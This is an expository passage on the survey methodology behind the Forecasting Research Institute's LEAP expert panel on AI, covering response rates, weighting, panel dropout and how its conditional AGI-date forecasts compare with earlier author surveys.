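### A response rate in two stages

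A panel loses people when they decline to join and again when members skip a wave. If 20% of the people approached join and 80% of members answer a particular wave, that wave includes answers from 16% (0.20 × 0.80) of those approached. Reporting only the 80% would overstate the overall response rate fivefold.

The gap between the two rates can be much wider. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* reports that 91% of the sampled members of Pew's panel of US adults responded to an August 2024 survey. The rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left.

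The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the most useful breakdown of LEAP respondents. It reports answers from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. They made up 82% of the 339 active members but only about 7% of everyone invited (both calculated). The number of people who accepted the invitation is missing, but this doesn't affect the 7%, which is the number of respondents divided by the number of people invited.

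FRI invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, a forecasting company, and 58 superforecasters answered Wave 2. If all 58 came from those invitations, the overall response rate was 87%, and the median for everyone invited would lie between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the answers received, whatever the others would have answered (calculated). The experts' response rate of 7% is too low for their answers to set any such bound. But the superforecasters were drawn from a short list of proven forecasters, so their high response rate doesn't make them representative of people who work on AI.

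### One category per person, and equal weights

FRI assigns each member to a single category, based on the main affiliation they report when they enroll. If FRI found someone through a much-cited computer science paper but they now work at an AI company, they count as an industry professional. FRI also took steps to remove people who appeared in more than one of its sources. The combined figure therefore avoids the double-counting that probably affected Müller and Bostrom's total. A drawback of single categories is that an economist employed by an AI company is not counted in the result for economists.

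The combined expert figure gives each category a weight of 25%, whatever its size. Policy researchers gave 35% of the expert answers in Wave 2, so before any other adjustment each industry answer counted about 1.7 times as much as a policy answer. These weights hardly reduce precision. The approximation that reduced Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses to about 97 gives the 277 answers here an effective sample size of about 265 (all calculated). Equal weighting is still a choice, since nobody knows what share of "experts on AI" should be economists.

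FRI then adjusts for seven other traits, including age, continent and employment at a leading AI lab. It uses raking, which changes people's weights to match the target for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample is close to all the targets. The targets come from the initial list of invitees.

The largest adjustment is for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to improve the world and includes many people worried about AI risk. FRI defined these ties broadly, to include anyone who works on AI safety. It found them among 28% of respondents and 14% of invitees, which would make people with ties about 2.4 times as likely to take part as the rest (calculated). Some of the difference may come from recommended members and others whom FRI left out of the comparison group. Even so, a twofold difference in willingness to respond seems quite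 possible, at least when the task is a year of forecasting about AI, though Paul Christiano considered one implausible for the 2023 author survey.

People at leading labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. After weighting, an answer from someone at a leading lab counts about twice as much as other answers, and one from someone with ties to effective altruism about a third as much (calculated). Murphy and colleagues report that weighting made no substantial difference to the results. That is reassuring about the traits they measured, but it doesn't show whether the lab employees who joined think like the much larger number who didn't.

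Pew Research Center also surveyed AI experts but didn't weight the results, because it didn't know the makeup of the whole expert population. FRI can use weights only because it treats its own list as the population. On that list, 60% of people live in North America and 14% in Asia. In the 2023 author survey, 39% of the respondents whose HLMI forecasts were sorted by region had studied in Asia. Residence and place of study are different measures, but FRI's list is clearly more American, and weighting the panel to match the list preserves that skew.

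### Dropout and changes of mind

Dropout can move a panel's average even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 150 members expect AGI in 2040 on average and another 150 expect it in 2080, for an overall average of 2060. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave, 135 and 105 remain, and the average falls to 2057.5. A reader who saw only the two averages would think the members' forecasts had moved two and a half years earlier.

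Some experts dropped out of LEAP early. Murphy and colleagues write that expert completions fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2 and by 4% between Waves 2 and 3. The 23% figure can't be right for experts, because 277 of them answered Wave 2. A 23% drop would mean about 360 had answered Wave 1, but only 339 experts completed any of the first three waves. Both percentages probably describe all participants, including the public. Expert completions fell by at most 18% between Waves 1 and 2 and by about 5% between Waves 2 and 3 (both calculated). The second drop ranged from 1.7% for economists to 7.2% for policy researchers. Because the categories have equal weights, this uneven loss doesn't give economists more influence, but it could still affect the results if the policy researchers who left had different views from those who stayed.

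Pay may not be enough to keep people on a panel. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, a preprint about online studies that run over several sessions, found that the rate of pay had no significant effect on retention. Participants with more experience of the survey platform were the most likely to complete every session. The participants were users of crowdsourcing platforms, so the finding may not apply to professors, but a panel could similarly lose its busiest members even if it pays them.

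Comparing the answers of people who respond both times removes the effect of dropout from the measured change and makes the estimate more precise. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.6, following 264 people measures change as precisely as surveying two separate samples of 660 people each (calculated from the formula for surveys that share respondents).

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 in mid-2025 and Wave 8 in April and May 2026. At most 399 people could have answered Wave 1, so at least 66% of those who did also answered Wave 8 (calculated). When the 2019 survey team recontacted authors who had responded in 2016, only 24% answered.

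In the repeated question, participants forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 a "technology of the millennium". The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although the averages changed little, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Surveying two separate samples could have shown the rise in the averages, but not how many participants had changed their forecasts this much in each direction.

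Matched answers still don't show how the people who left have changed. Membership may also change the people who stay. They can compare their forecasts with those of other members and later see how accurate their own were, so some will probably move toward the group. That may well improve their forecasts, but it makes these members less typical of experts who never joined.

### AGI by 2050, on certain conditions

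FRI's post on Wave 8, despite its title, gives no earlier answers on AGI dates for comparison. FRI asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't give these results by category in the post. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the categories were small and rarely statistically significant. Most categories had about 60 people, so these tests were about as weak as the one for citations in the 2023 author survey.

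The superforecasters' 2047 happens to be the year in which the 2023 author survey put a 50% chance of HLMI, but the two dates don't mean the same thing. LEAP's years apply only to futures in which the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100. To remove that condition, multiply by the 80%. For someone who gave the median expert answer to every part of the question, the results are:

| By the year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Chance without the condition (calculated) |
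| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

This person's overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The author surveys don't need this correction, because the curves fitted to people's answers all rise to 100% eventually.

The milestones also differ. FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labor. HLMI in the author surveys includes physical work, covers every task and has to be cheaper than human workers. FRI's AGI should therefore usually come first, even though the 90th-percentile standard is demanding. Yet the panel's experts gave a later date than the surveyed authors did, with or without the condition. The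 panel's experts may be more cautious, or the difference may come from the questions. Confusingly, a footnote in FRI's post defines AGI differently, in terms of the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

FRI's question is also about what panelists will say, so it could resolve after the technology arrives if many of them are slow to agree that it has. The result depends on who is on the panel at the time, too. If members who doubt that AGI is possible leave sooner than the rest, a majority could form earlier even if machines are no more capable.
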